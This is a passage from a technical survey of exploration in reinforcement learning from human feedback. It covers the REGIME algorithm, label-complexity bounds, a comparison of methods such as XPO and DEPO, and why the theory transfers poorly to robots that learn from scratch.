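Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, in *How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL?* (2023), separate exploration from labelling altogether. Their algorithm, REGIME, assumes that the reward is linear in known features, but the agent doesn't need to know in advance how its environment works:

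1. Let the agent interact with the environment and learn a model of it.
2. Use this model to find the two policies whose expected features differ most in a direction that the pairs chosen so far cover poorly.
3. Add this pair to the plan, update the measure of coverage and repeat step 2 until there are enough pairs.
4. Run both policies of each pair once, and ask people to compare the resulting trajectories.
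5. Fit the reward to all the labels and compute the best policy.

People can label all the pairs in parallel, without waiting for the agent to retrain. Because the choice of trajectories does not depend on any reward, people can reuse the same trajectories to teach several tasks.

The drawback is that REGIME explores every direction in feature space, including those that never affect the best policy. For the table-cleaning robot, that includes different ways of waving its arm, which greedy sampling would soon stop selecting for comparison.

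REGIME's guarantee is consistent with the 2017 Pong result, where collecting every label at the start worked poorly, because the clips labelled in that experiment came from an untrained policy. REGIME would first have to learn the game well enough to plan trajectories that include winning shots. That is possible in a small environment with known features, but for a complex robot, learning a model that is accurate for every policy may be harder than learning the task.

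The bound on the number of labels is proportional to κ²d²/ε², among other factors, where κ is again the largest possible value of 1/[p(1 − p)]. For trajectories whose rewards differ by up to 10, κ² is about 490 million. Zhan and colleagues therefore also analyse comparisons between single actions. The bound then depends on how much one action can change the total reward, which can be much less than the difference in reward between two complete trajectories.

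### How the positive and negative results fit together

The table shows where each method gets its pairs and whether its bound grows exponentially.

| Method | Source of the two behaviours | Exponential in η | Exponential in the reward range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy sampling, regularised regret | Current and reference policies | Yes | Assumes a range of 1 |
| Greedy sampling, top response only | Current policy | Yes | Yes |
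| XPO | Current and reference policies | No | Yes |
| SE-POPO | Current policy and an earlier one | No | No |
| DEPO | Current policy and an earlier one | No | Yes |
| REGIME | Two exploratory policies | No KL penalty | Yes |

The theorems for greedy sampling are compatible with the example in which it fails because both contain a term that grows exponentially with η. Greedy sampling eventually succeeds for any fixed η, but the time it takes can grow exponentially with η.

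How much it matters to miss the best response depends on ε, the probability that the reference policy gives it. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best regularised policy can give that response with a probability of at most about ε × exp(η). Suppose ε is one in 100,000. At η = 1, the best regularised policy would hardly ever give the response, so missing it adds almost nothing to the KL-regularised regret. At η = 10, the best regularised policy might give it 18% of the time, but a program would need to sample about 100,000 responses from the reference policy to see it once. If ε is 1% instead, the response also matters at η = 10, but random sampling is enough to find it because it would appear about once in 100 responses.

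Deliberate exploration is therefore most valuable for responses that are rare at first but common under the target policy. Typical training settings allow such responses. The XPO experiment used β = 0.1 (η = 10), and DEPO worked best with β = 0.03 (η ≈ 33). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor exp(η) is more than 10¹⁴ at DEPO's setting. The small gains from exploration in these experiments suggest that the starting models already gave good responses often enough for ordinary sampling to find them, or that the practical bonuses explore less than the theoretical ones.

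All the guarantees also assume that the candidates include the required reward function or policy, and that the program finds the exact best fit. Exploration does not help if the reward model is too small to represent the judge's preferences, as in Gauthier and colleagues' simulation.

### Robots that learn from scratch

The greedy-sampling theorems treat a whole response as a single action and assume that the reference policy already gives good responses reasonably often. A chatbot trained on example answers may do so, but a robot that starts with random movements usually does not.

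Suppose a robot chooses one of four movements at each of ten steps, and only one sequence completes the task. A random policy performs that sequence with probability 4⁻¹⁰, about one in a million. If success has a reward of 1 and failure has a reward of 0, the best regularised policy succeeds half the time only when exp(η) is about a million. With 50 steps, exp(η) would have to exceed 10³⁰. A stronger KL penalty makes the bound smaller, but then even the best regularised policy rarely completes the task.

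Most robot benchmarks are easier because small improvements already earn some reward, so the robot never has to find a rare sequence by chance. PEBBLE and QPA also have no fixed reference policy, so the robot's behaviour can keep moving away from where it started. This may explain why recent queries work well on walking tasks, but the theorems do not cover this setting because they measure every policy's distance from the same fixed reference policy.

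Random outcomes are a separate difficulty. The formula for the best regularised policy multiplies the probability of each complete response by an exponential factor. A language model can adjust these probabilities individually because it controls every token. A robot controls its movements but not whether a cup slips from its gripper, so repeating a movement more often makes both its lucky and unlucky outcomes more frequent. XPO's proof covers only deterministic environments, and Xie and colleagues believe the DPO loss would need further changes to suit random ones. Wu and colleagues leave tasks with several steps to future work.

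The theory behind REGIME fits robots better, since it allows for random outcomes and does not need a good starting policy. PEBBLE's exploration phase is a rough practical counterpart to REGIME's, but it does not have to cover everything the robot might do, because PEBBLE makes new queries as the policy improves.
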